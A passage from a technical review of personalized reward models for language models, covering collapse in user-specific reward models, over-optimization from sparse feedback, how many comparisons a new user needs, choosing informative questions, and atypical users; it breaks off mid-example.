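Zhang and He attribute collapse partly to users whose candidates all have similar quality scores. A model trained to minimize squared error on such a user can do fairly well by always predicting the average. On product reviews, predictions collapsed for 30% of the users with less varied scores, compared with 10% of the others. There was no such difference on another task, writing posts about a topic.

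Their remedy is to have the reward model predict both a score m and a variance s² for each candidate. For a candidate whose true quality is y, the loss is

½ log s² + (y − m)² / (2s²)

The gradient with respect to m is (m − y)/s², so candidates that are hard to predict, and that the model gives a large variance, have less influence on the model's scores. The log term stops the model from giving every candidate a large variance. A second loss trains the model to separate the best candidates from the rest.

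Averaged over the five tasks, this reduced collapse from 15% of users to none, and negative correlations from 25% of requests to 6%. With 30 candidates, selection achieved 51% to 84% of the gain that a perfect selector would. Making the model smaller didn't help on headlines, where cutting the number of adaptable parameters to a quarter left both failure rates about the same.

The variance is useful only during training. Zhang and He also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each score when selecting candidates, to avoid uncertain ones. This never did better than choosing the candidate with the highest m, and large penalties made the results worse.

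These experiments provide little evidence about new users, because Zhang and He exclude people with little data. Their user-specific models also don't use meta-learning, so each one learns only from a single person's history. A model that starts from what other users have in common might avoid collapse in a different way.

### Whether selection uses the personal information

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested methods that learn across users on the task of explaining why a product or place would suit a particular person. Each method received comparisons from up to eight of the user's past interactions, then picked one of 64 new candidates. ROUGE scores determined which response in each comparison counted as preferred.

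GPO had the highest ROUGE scores, with 0.269 on Amazon data, 0.196 on Yelp and 0.174 on Google. VPL scored 0.263, 0.192 and 0.170. A small ranking model given the user's profile but no preference labels almost matched VPL, at 0.264, 0.191 and 0.169. *SynthesizeMe*'s picks were close to random and scored 0.196 on Amazon, which suggests that GPO's selection improved the Amazon explanations by about 0.07.

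Almost none of that improvement came from information about the individual user. When the researchers gave each trained method another user's fitted parameters or examples, the scores changed by at most 0.0008. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the language model already had the user's profile when it wrote the candidates. All 64 were personalized to some extent, so the reward model only had to judge which was closest to the user's own text. An adapted reward model might contribute more if the candidates came from a model that was given no information about the user.

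Both studies measure overlap with a text the user wrote, not what the user would prefer to read. Someone who writes rambling reviews may still want a chatbot to be concise. Participants in the human study of FSPO did say which responses they preferred, but the study didn't separate the effect of personalization from a general improvement in quality.

### Why a reward from few comparisons is easy to over-optimize

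Choosing the highest-scoring response favors responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of 30 raises the predicted reward by about 2.3 and the true quality by 1.8. A model that learns from only a few comparisons is more likely to have larger errors. If their standard deviation is 2, the predicted reward rises by 4.6 but the true quality by only 0.9, so the less accurate model appears to produce the greater improvement.

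Independent errors only reduce the benefit, but systematic errors can make the responses worse than average. Suppose Ana labels ten comparisons between answers of 150 to 300 words and always chooses the shorter one. Her labels fit the rules "the shorter the better" and "about 120 words is ideal" equally well. Both rules make the same predictions on other answers in that range, so held-out accuracy on similar comparisons can't be used to choose between them. If the reward model learns the first rule, reinforcement learning can keep shortening the answers until they are useless, because none of her comparisons included an answer that was too short. Selecting from the language model's ordinary answers is safer because the result can't be shorter than the shortest candidate.

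When a user's labels are consistent, training with the log loss keeps widening the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses. Ten labels are much less likely to contain a contradiction than a hundred. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.5, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by about seven, and a three-point gap multiplies them by about 400. Without regularization, the users the system knows least about could therefore get the most extreme responses.

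Zhang and He's results show that limited data affects headline selection even with their improved reward model. They trained the model on part of each user's headline history and measured the ROUGE score of the selected headline. A random choice scored about 0.128.

| Share of history | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
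| 25% | 0.134 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| 100% | – | – | – | 0.179 |

With a tenth of the history, adding candidates made the selected headline worse, and most of the benefit was gone by 30 candidates. With half the history, the score rose up to 15 candidates and then fell. Because these users had unusually long histories, a tenth may still be more data than a new user would provide.

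Cai and colleagues warn that limited, narrow feedback makes personal rewards more prone to this kind of exploitation, and suggest regularization and external checks. Their design already limits such exploitation because a user's ten comparisons can change only how the model mixes two shared reward functions. The comparisons can't add a rule such as "the shorter the better" unless the shared functions already contain it. But any flaw in the shared functions affects every user, and adaptation can worsen it by giving the flawed function more weight.

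## How many comparisons a new user must give

The number of comparisons a new user must give depends on how much users differ, how many weights the system has to set for each person, and how much it has already learned from other users. In simulations, adapted reward models have started to outperform a shared one after one to ten comparisons, but with real people, fifty comparisons have improved results by only about one percentage point.

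### What a comparison can tell

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of user, which is 16 with four comparisons and 1,024 with ten. Reaching this limit requires every comparison to split the kinds of user that are still possible into two equally likely groups. If 90% of the remaining users would make the same choice, the label carries only 0.47 bits of information on average, and it carries none if all of them would.

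Noise lowers the limit further. Suppose people pick the response they like less with probability q. Each label then carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. For q = 0.2 this is 0.28 bits. Ten perfect labels could identify one of 1,024 equally common kinds of user, but with this much noise it would take at least 36 labels to do so reliably.

Predicting a user's choices takes less information than identifying the user exactly. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. Each user has a 70% chance of liking each property, so identifying one takes about 11.5 bits, or at least 12 comparisons on average. But two users who differ only in their taste for alliteration will agree on most comparisons, so a model can predict well for both without distinguishing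 them.

### The error in K weights

Many reward models describe a user by K weights on shared features. How precisely n comparisons determine those weights follows from the curvature of the log loss. For a comparison with feature difference x, the curvature is

p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where p is the probability that the user prefers the first response. Adding this up over all the comparisons gives a matrix that shows how sharply the data pin down the weights, and its inverse approximates the variance of the errors in them.

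If the choices are nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4. If the feature differences average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, x xᵀ averages to the identity matrix. The sum is then about n/4 times the identity, and each weight has an error variance of 4/n. Over all K weights, the expected squared error is

4K / n

After ten comparisons, each weight has a standard error of about 0.63. Cutting that in half takes forty.

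Other users provide a prior for a new user's weights. Suppose each weight has a variance of 0.25 across the population. Guessing the population average for a new user then gives a squared error of 0.25 per weight. Fitting ten comparisons from scratch gives an error of 0.4, and a fit from scratch beats the average only after 16 comparisons.

Combining the two sources does better than either. Their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, giving 4 from the prior and n/4 from the comparisons. The remaining variance per weight is 1 / (4 + n/4), so the comparisons remove a share of the original uncertainty equal to

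n / (n + 16)

Ten comparisons remove about 38% and fifty about 76%. The last column of the table converts these percentages into the chance that the model correctly predicts which of two responses the new user favors, when the average user likes both equally.

| Comparisons | Uncertainty removed | Favored response predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 20% | 65% |
| 10 | 38% | 71% |
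| 16 | 50% | 75% |
| 50 | 76% | 84% |
| 150 | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy on actual choices would be lower, because people don't always pick the response they favor. With two weights of this size, the user's choices on such pairs are close to random. The model would correctly predict about 58% of them after ten comparisons and 61% after fifty. Even with perfect knowledge of the user, it would predict only 63%.

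The number 16 comes from dividing 4 by the population variance. If the variance were four times as large, four comparisons would remove half the uncertainty, and if it were a quarter as large, it would take 64. Smaller differences between users therefore take more comparisons to learn, and learning them is less valuable.

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), uses a prior of this kind. It fits a new user's weights with a penalty of β/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, so β = 4 would correspond to a prior variance of 0.25. However, the penalty pulls the weights toward zero, where all responses score the same, instead of toward a meta-learned starting point.

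### What the calculation assumes

The calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the shared features are correct and complete, that a user's weights are the same for every subject, and that every choice is nearly even. If one response scores three points higher than the other, p(1 − p) is 0.045, and the comparison gives about a fifth as much information about the weights as an even one.

The formula for the share of uncertainty removed does not contain K, but it is accurate only when the comparisons outnumber the weights. Ten comparisons can give information about at most ten directions in the space of weights. With 32 weights, at least 22 directions stay as uncertain as before, and ten random comparisons remove about 19% of the uncertainty instead of the 38% the formula gives.

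The comparisons are also random here. A system that selects its questions can learn the same amount from fewer, as the next section explains.

### Measured curves for simulated users

Barreto and colleagues provide the most detailed curve. They trained their model on 60 simulated raters, then fitted its 32 coefficients to each new user. The ranges are 99% confidence intervals over five runs.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy | Range |
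|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | ± 2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% | ± 1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% | ± 1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% | ± 7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | ± 3.3 |
| 70 | 78.4% | ± 2.2 |
| 90 | 79.0% | ± 1.7 |

A shared model scored 62.6%, so new users were better off with it until they had given somewhere between five and ten comparisons. The objective for fitting the coefficients has no term that pulls them toward the average rater's. With one, accuracy would probably have started near the shared model's instead of near 50%.

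Barreto and colleagues attribute the low initial scores to the many combinations of 13 tastes that fit a handful of labels. That explains a slow rise, but not a jump of nearly 12 points between five and ten comparisons. They added the tests with one, three and five comparisons as an extension of the original experiment, so a difference in procedure may have contributed to the jump.

Accuracy barely improves beyond thirty comparisons. These users never contradict themselves, so a model with the right features and enough comparisons could approach 100%. The remaining errors after 90 comparisons probably come mostly from the learned features. More comparisons also did little for the models with several hidden layers. Increasing the number per user from ten to 100 raised the three-layer version from 55.4% to 57.1% and the five-layer version from 52.4% to 56.2%, but both remained below the shared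 model.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same design, but with weights that are positive and sum to one. They trained it on 1,000 simulated PersonalLLM users with 45 comparisons each, then adapted it to 1,000 new users with nine comparisons each. When nearly every user followed one of the ten underlying reward models, LoRe scored 93.3% on new users and a shared model scored 86.4%. When users mixed the ten more evenly, LoRe scored 96.1% and the shared model 93.1%.

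Nine comparisons are plenty for the first of these populations. Distinguishing ten kinds of user takes at least four labels, and the simulated users always chose consistently between their highest- and lowest-scored responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users each have two traits, such as a preference for long answers or for informal ones. The traits form 84 possible combinations, so telling them all apart takes at least seven labels. The next table compares PReF with VPL, the variational encoder, and with PAL, which places users among a set of shared prototypes.

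| Comparisons from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate preferred from rejected responses, but the caption calls them win rates against unpersonalized responses. AUC and win rates can't be compared with each other or with accuracy. PReF beat a shared model with five comparisons, and most of its improvement came within ten, whichever measure is correct.

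Shenfeld and colleagues also varied K, the number of base reward functions. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than six functions brought little further improvement. Each extra function can help describe users more precisely but adds another weight to estimate, which is the trade-off in the 4K/n formula.

### Measured results for real people

LoRe's published results on real people look much better than those from a later attempt to reproduce them. Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on the same two datasets, with representations from the same Skywork reward model. The table gives accuracy for new users, using the version of TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user.

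| Data | Tested by | Shared model | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | +10.0 |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| TL;DR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3% | 66.7% | +2.4 |
| TL;DR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2% | 68.8% | +0.6 |

Bose and colleagues' PRISM result is poor evidence that four comparisons are enough. New users in that test gave 3.9 comparisons on average, and those in both TL;DR tests gave fifty. It would be surprising if four comparisons produced a ten-point gain on PRISM while fifty produced a two-point gain on TL;DR. Four comparisons could have such a large effect if people fell into a few very different types, but then the other methods that Cai and colleagues tested should have benefited too, and none gained even one point on PRISM with the same embeddings. The shared models in Bose and colleagues' tests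 were also three to four points weaker, which makes LoRe's gains look larger.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user as an ideal point, and responses closer to that point should please the user more. Each ideal point is a weighted average of prototypes that all users share, so the system only has to learn the weights for a new user. Before the user has labeled anything, it can use the training users' average weights.

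In Bose and colleagues' PRISM test, PAL scored 70.8% on training users but only 59.0% on new ones, two points below the shared model. Both groups had given about the same number of comparisons, but PAL's shared components had been trained on the first group's choices and may have overfit to those users. Cai and colleagues found almost no gap between training users and new ones (61.7% and 61.4%), but PAL was again below the shared model.

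Cai and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from new users on PRISM and TL;DR. Accuracy rose steadily with more comparisons for every method they tested this way, and Meta Reward Modeling was the most accurate at every number. GPO and VPL did better than LoRe with few comparisons, and LoRe needed more before it improved noticeably. On PRISM, GPO and VPL only roughly matched the shared model with every available comparison, which implies that they did worse than the shared model with fewer.

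Results differ on whether encoders benefit from longer histories. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's user vectors hardly changed as they added comparisons, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulation VPL stopped improving after ten. Cai and colleagues, however, found steady gains. Differences in the length of training histories may explain some of this, since an encoder trained only on short histories may not learn to use long ones.

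In a small study, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people preferred personalized responses, rather than how well a model predicted their choices. They gave 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two responses per prompt. Each volunteer's first 15 choices set their weights on base functions learned from simulated users. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's usual response and one personalized with those weights, and they preferred the personalized one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). A system can therefore produce preferred responses after 15 comparisons. But as in the human study of FSPO, nobody saw responses personalized for somebody else, so it is unknown how much those 15 comparisons contributed.

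### Number of training users

A new user's comparisons are only useful if the shared features can express that user's tastes, and those features come from the training users. Barreto and colleagues' bound separates the effect of more training users from that of more comparisons per user. Let M be the number of raters and T the number of comparisons from each. For a given model, with a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the training loss and the loss on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

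(1 / 3M) × [ g + √( g² + 18gM (V₁/T + V₂) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is the variance of the loss across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and V₂ is the variance across raters of each rater's average loss. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the V₁ term.

As an invented example, suppose V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 60 raters who each label one comparison, the bound is 0.10. If the same raters each labeled an unlimited number, it would fall to 0.06. With 600 raters and one comparison each, it would be 0.03. For large M, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

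A second version of the bound, for models that learn from the data, adds a penalty for the model's flexibility. This version also covers adaptation if adaptation is part of the training procedure, as it is in meta-learning. But it describes how well performance on the training users predicts performance on other users, not how many comparisons a new user must give.

### Diversity of training users

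Training users also have to differ in the relative weight they give each feature. Suppose a reward depends on brevity and warmth, and every training user cares exactly twice as much about warmth as about brevity, with weights such as (1, 2), (2, 4) or (−1, −2). Their choices reveal only the combination brevity + 2 × warmth, so nothing in training leads the model to learn the two features separately. If a new user likes brevity but not warmth, the model will predict their choices poorly however many comparisons they give, because no setting of the adaptable weights describes their preferences.

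Kang (2026) proves a formal version of this idea in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. As in LoRe and PReF, each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, and the system learns both the weights and the features from users' choices. Kang measures performance by regret, the total reward users lose because the system's top-ranked response is not their favorite. Under Kang's diversity condition, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Without that condition, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class.

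The condition holds if the average of λλᵀ over users has full rank, where λ is a user's weight vector. In the example, λ is always a multiple of (1, 2), so the matrix has rank one. Changing the features in the direction (2, −1) doesn't affect any user's reward, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so no amount of data from these users would reveal an error in that direction. Full rank requires at least K users with different tastes. The condition itself is slightly weaker than full rank, because it ignores directions that could never change which response is best for any user.

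The theorem assumes that every user's favorite response leads the next best by some minimum margin. It covers a fixed set of users who all contribute data, so it doesn't directly apply to new users. Kang's main simulation has ten users, ten features and a population that meets the margin condition. Regret levels off as predicted, but this illustrates the result only for the case where the condition holds.

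Kang's condition resembles one from the general theory of shared representations, which does deal with new tasks. For linear models, that theory gives the error on a new task as roughly the sum of two terms, leaving out constants:

dK / (MT) + K / n

Here d is the number of inputs the model uses to build its K features, and n is the number of examples from the new task. The first term is the error in the shared features, and the second is the error in the new user's weights. The formula applies only if the training tasks are diverse enough to reveal all K features.

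Once n is large enough, the first term dominates, and further comparisons from the new user hardly help. This may already be the case on PRISM, where Bose and colleagues' 643 training users supplied about 2,500 comparisons in total, while two base functions on Skywork's 4,096 numbers have 8,192 parameters. Their PersonalLLM experiment had 45,000 training comparisons, which may be one more reason why adaptation works better in simulations. But Skywork's representation already emphasizes qualities that matter to people, so the number of parameters overstates how much the model has to learn.

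The two formulas have different implications for collecting data. In the second, only the total number of training comparisons matters, because it assumes the raters' tastes are diverse. Under Barreto and colleagues' bound, it is better to have more raters. For a developer who doesn't know how varied the raters' tastes are, recruiting more people is safer than asking the same people for more labels.

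### When the shared model serves a new user better

If a system's prior exactly matches how much users vary, combining it with a new user's comparisons reduces the expected error from the first comparison onward. Overestimating that variation can make the adapted model less accurate than the shared one. For example, suppose the true variance is 0.05 per weight but the system assumes 0.25. The shared model's squared error is 0.05 per weight, while the adapted model's is 0.08 after ten comparisons because the system treats noise in the labels as personal taste. The adapted model remains less accurate until the user has given 48 comparisons.

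LoRe's result in Cai and colleagues' PRISM test fits this pattern. LoRe learns new users' weights without a meta-learned starting point, and it scored 1.1 points below the shared model. FSPO also needed more than four examples to beat a shared model.

A developer can check whether adaptation helped by holding back some of each user's comparisons and scoring the adapted and unadapted models on them. For one person, this test has very little power. Only comparisons on which the two models make different predictions count, and the adapted model would have to be right on at least five of these, with no misses, for the result to have less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. If the models disagree on 10% of comparisons, getting five disagreements takes about fifty held-back comparisons, far more than a new user will supply.

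The test works better across many users. The developer takes existing users who were not in the training data, adapts the model to each one's first 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 comparisons, and measures how accurately it predicts the same later comparisons each time. The test uses each user's first comparisons instead of a random sample because people may begin with unusual prompts. For new users, the developer can start adapting at the number of comparisons where average accuracy passes the shared model's.

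Measuring the gain from adaptation takes a lot of data if the gain is small. Suppose the adapted and unadapted models disagree on 10% of comparisons and adaptation raises accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, as Meta Reward Modeling did on PRISM. The adapted model is then right in only 53.5% of the disagreements. For the gain to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 8,000 held-out comparisons, or 800 users with ten each.

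The system can switch gradually instead of at a single cutoff by scoring each response with a weighted average of the two models, giving the adapted model a weight of n / (n + c). In the worked example with a variance of 0.25, the best c for weights fitted from scratch is 16. In practice, the developer can choose the c that gives the lowest log loss on held-back comparisons. This value suits users on average, but for some users more comparisons don't help at all.

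## Choosing which comparisons to ask

If a new user labels randomly chosen comparisons, many will be pairs that almost everyone would label the same way. Judging by the sizes of UF-P-2 with and without the pairs on which its two types of user agree, only about one random comparison in eight would help to tell the types apart. At that rate, a user who answers eight comparisons has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no useful ones. A system can instead choose comparisons that are more likely to be useful. In some simulations this has cut the number of questions by half or more, but in others it has made very little difference.

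### Expected information gain

The standard way to rank questions is by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user, averaged over the possible answers. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, then

gain = H(user type) − average of H(user type | answer)

Suppose a new user is equally likely to be either of two types, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The first type picks response A 70% of the time and the second type 30%. If the user picks A, the probability that they are the first type rises to 0.7, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Picking B leaves the same amount, so the expected information gain is 0.12 bits.

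| First type picks A | Second type picks A | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

Nobody can predict the answer to the pair in the second row, but the answer reveals nothing about the user's type, because both types are equally undecided. A system that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would rate this pair as highly as the one in the last row. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which more answers can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the answers. Expected information gain counts only epistemic uncertainty.

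The gain also depends on earlier answers. After one answer to a 90%/10% pair, the system is 90% sure of the user's type, and a second pair of the same quality adds only 0.21 bits. With more than two types, the system learns more by asking about a difference between the types that are still plausible. Most procedures therefore choose each question after seeing the previous answer.

### Matching a newcomer to earlier users

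Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested this approach with 20 people in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. Each participant judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. On average, any two participants agreed on 62% of the pairs, and the group split 10–10 or 11–9 on 106 of them.

Their method describes a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier ones. It starts with equal weights and asks about the pair with the largest expected gain. It then raises the weights of the earlier users most likely to have given the same answer, and repeats. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds the 100 most similar pairs in the data and combines the earlier users' labels using these weights.

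Peng and colleagues treated each participant in turn as the new user. Accuracy was 61.12% with no questions and 62.05% after eight. They did not test randomly chosen questions, so it is unclear how much of this small gain came from how the questions were chosen.

In a second study, 12 new people each answered eight selected questions and then compared screens made for them. Screens picked by the method won 60% of their comparisons, while screens that a language model picked from the same candidates, using the person's written description of their taste, won 51%. But the method also draws on 20 people's pooled judgments, which were useful before the newcomer answered anything. The study did not include a version with equal weights, so it can't show how much the eight answers contributed.

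### Using uncertainty about the user

The encoder in Variational Preference Learning represents a user as a probability distribution over vectors. Poddar and colleagues use this distribution to choose questions. They sample many possible sets of comparisons, estimate how much the user's labels on each set would reveal about the vector, and ask the most informative set. In simulated robot control, this gave the same performance with half as many queries. They did not test it on language, where the encoder's distribution is a poor measure of uncertainty.

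The method chooses the whole set of comparisons before the user answers any of them, so it can't use earlier answers to choose later comparisons. It also treats every pattern of labels as equally likely. For a pair that everyone answers the same way, the calculation gives half the weight to an answer that nobody gives. That answer never appeared in the encoder's training data, and if the encoder's output for it is unusual, a useless question could look informative.

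In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues choose one pair at a time. Let x be the difference between two responses' scores on the base reward functions, and let C be the curvature matrix for the user's weights, including the prior. The method picks the pair with the largest value of

√(xᵀ C⁻¹ x)

which is proportional to the uncertainty in the gap between the two responses' rewards. For example, suppose the weights on brevity and warmth each start with a variance of 0.25. Four evenly balanced comparisons that differ by one unit of brevity reduce the variance for brevity to 0.20 and leave the variance for warmth unchanged, so the next question should be about warmth. In a simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

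A question can reveal something about a user without improving the predictions the system needs to make. For example, learning someone's taste in poetry doesn't help if they only ask for code. Wang, Zollo and colleagues train a language model on earlier respondents' answers, then use it to simulate how each possible question would change its predictions on the questions of interest. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a user vector, and stops asking when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's value.

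On real answers to the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the gain from a full history, while standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. But survey respondents say directly what they value, for example whether religion is important in their lives. A choice between two chatbot responses is usually a less direct sign of someone's values, so it may not be possible to skip as large a share of the comparisons.

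### Allowing for wrong answers

A system could use binary search, choosing each pair to split the remaining candidate users in half and discarding the half that disagrees with the answer. This works only if users never make mistakes, because a single wrong answer would discard the right candidate. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with ANOLE, a method for robots that learn a new goal from a person's comparisons of movements.

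ANOLE draws a pool of candidate goals and predicts how a person with each goal would answer each question. It keeps count of how many answers contradict each candidate, and allows for a fixed number of mistakes. A candidate's weight is the number of ways in which the remaining answers could turn out without exceeding that limit. With K questions in total, k already answered, a limit of E mistakes and e contradictions so far, the weight is

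Σ C(K − k, j), for j = 0 to E − e

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Suppose the limit is two mistakes in ten answers and six questions remain. A candidate with no contradictions has weight 1 + 6 + 15 = 22. One contradiction reduces this to 7, two reduce it to 1, and three reduce it to 0. ANOLE asks the question that divides the total weight most evenly between the two possible answers. After the last question, it chooses the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

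Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated robot tasks with ten questions each, and reversed each answer with 20% probability. ANOLE did better than binary search, random questions and an encoder that inferred the goal from random comparisons. When no answers were reversed, binary search did just as well, so ANOLE's advantage over it came from tolerating wrong answers.

At a 20% error rate, about a third of users would make more than two mistakes, the most that ANOLE allows for. In a trial with human labels, only 6.2% of answers were wrong, and at that rate 2% of users would exceed the limit. But the labeler was judging movements against an assigned goal, and people choosing between chatbot responses may be less consistent.

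### Asking about criteria instead of responses

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a method that asks new users directly how much they want a quality such as humor or formal definitions. CAPE learns from earlier users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It might ask about formal definitions next if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humor if the user likes that tone. It then predicts the user's preferences on every criterion, including those it never asked about.

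The tests used simulated users, who cared about two to four criteria on average. Each method could ask five questions before a language model wrote a personalized response. Scores ran from 0, for a response written with no preference information, to 100, for one written with the user's full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 over four subject areas, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. On mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions.

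Using the average user's preferences without asking any questions scored 75.5, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Most of that gain came from the learned correlations rather than the choice of questions. The same model closed 21% of the performance gap with random questions and 24% with selected ones. Five selected questions did as well as six random ones.

This saving is much smaller than in PReF's simulation, possibly because even a random CAPE question tells us something about the user. Each question concerns a single criterion, and the correlations between criteria mean the answer also helps predict the user's views on others. A random pair of responses, by contrast, may not differ in any way that matters to the user.

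### Choosing pairs during ordinary use

A service can also learn from users' ordinary questions by showing two answers to each and recording which one the user chooses. Every uninformative or badly chosen pair then gives the user worse answers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measures this loss as regret, the sum of the amounts by which the two answers fall short of the user's best option. If the best answer is worth 1 and the two shown are worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

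The benchmark for CODuel simulates 350 students who arrive one after another and each ask a tutor 24 questions. The system starts with no preference data and chooses two of six teaching styles for each question. CODuel builds a model of the student population from completed sessions and uses it as the starting belief about each new student. The table shows how much of the avoidable regret from choosing pairs at random each method removed for three groups of students.

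| Method | New written profiles | Combined traits | Combined traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| CODuel without earlier students' data | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Choosing pairs for how informative they are contributed almost nothing to these results. CODuel can show a pair that looks worse now if the student's choice is likely to improve answers later in the session. On the students used for development, this reduced regret by 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two best-looking styles may already make an informative comparison, since the system is often unsure which is better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests that selecting pairs by uncertainty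 may also add little when training shared models on preferences, if the candidate responses are already varied.

Earlier users' data can also hurt performance. In a simulated population with no shared structure, using the population model without a safeguard produced 13% more regret than learning about each user separately. CODuel avoids this by using the population model only while it predicts completed users' choices better than separate learning does.

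### Tastes that the questions miss

Expected information gain depends on the model used to calculate it. Suppose the model contains only Ana's type, who picks the short answer 90% of the time, and Ben's type, who picks the long one 90% of the time. A new user, Cleo, cares only about whether an answer cites sources, so when the system asks her eight questions about length, she answers at random. Her answers have a 73% chance of splitting unevenly, in which case the system will assign a probability of at least 98.8% to one of the two types.

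Asking more questions by the same rule won't correct the mistake. Ana's and Ben's types would give the same answers about sources, so a question on that subject has an expected gain of zero and the system never asks it. Random comparisons are less efficient for familiar users, but some would be between responses that differ in their sources.

CODuel reserves part of its initial probability for users unlike any previous users. With the published settings, this share is at least 20/(20 + n) after n users, which is half after 20 users and about 5% after 350. Because of this share, questions on which all the known user types agree still have some value. However, it covers only new combinations of the features the model already has.

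### Pairs unlike ordinary responses

The most informative pair may be one that would never come up in normal use. PReF finds the most uncertain direction in the space of weights, then generates two responses at opposite ends of it, instead of only selecting from existing responses. If that direction is length, the user might have to choose between a 30-word response and a 900-word one. Picking the 30-word response is weak evidence of whether they would prefer 150 words to 250.

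Selected comparisons also differ from the random ones that developers usually use to train encoders and in-context models to adapt. A model trained only on random support sets may misread eight extreme pairs. Developers could reduce this mismatch by training with the same selection rule. Even then, updating the language model can change the responses users see, and Peng and colleagues warn that these may involve different trade-offs from those the preference model learned, even if users' tastes stay the same.

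### The effort of answering

Eight comparisons of app screens take about two to three minutes, but reading eight pairs of 250-word responses takes about 16 minutes at 250 words per minute. Xu, Adams and colleagues note that people answer less carefully as a long survey goes on, so extra questions can also lower the quality of the answers.

Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. Peng and colleagues found that participants settled some comparisons in seconds and took much longer over others, and that some people changed their choices on contested pairs. A system that assumes every answer is equally reliable will overestimate what it learns from contested pairs. Because answer times vary, a system may also do better to maximize information per minute rather than per question. A 0.12-bit question that takes ten seconds yields about 0.7 bits per minute, more than a 0.53-bit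 question that takes a full minute.

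## Atypical users: what fails and what helps

A new user's choices can be hard to predict for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but consistent taste | Dislikes brevity and formality when most people like both | Predictions improve, but late |
| Taste the model cannot express | Cares only about sources, which the model's features leave out | Predictions stay poor |
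| Inconsistent answers | Often chooses differently when asked again | Predictions soon reach a low ceiling |
| Changing preferences | Used to want short answers and now wants long ones | Old comparisons mislead the model |

Any of the four problems could cause a few badly predicted labels, so a handful of comparisons is rarely enough to identify which one is responsible.

### A rare but consistent taste

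Take again the reward model that scores responses on brevity and formality, with starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a step size of 0.5. A new user dislikes both qualities and gives three comparisons, with feature differences of (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5). The model initially gives each of these choices a probability of 0.38, so each comparison pulls the weights with a strength of 0.62. The total pull is

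0.62 × (−1.5, −1.5) ≈ (−0.93, −0.93)

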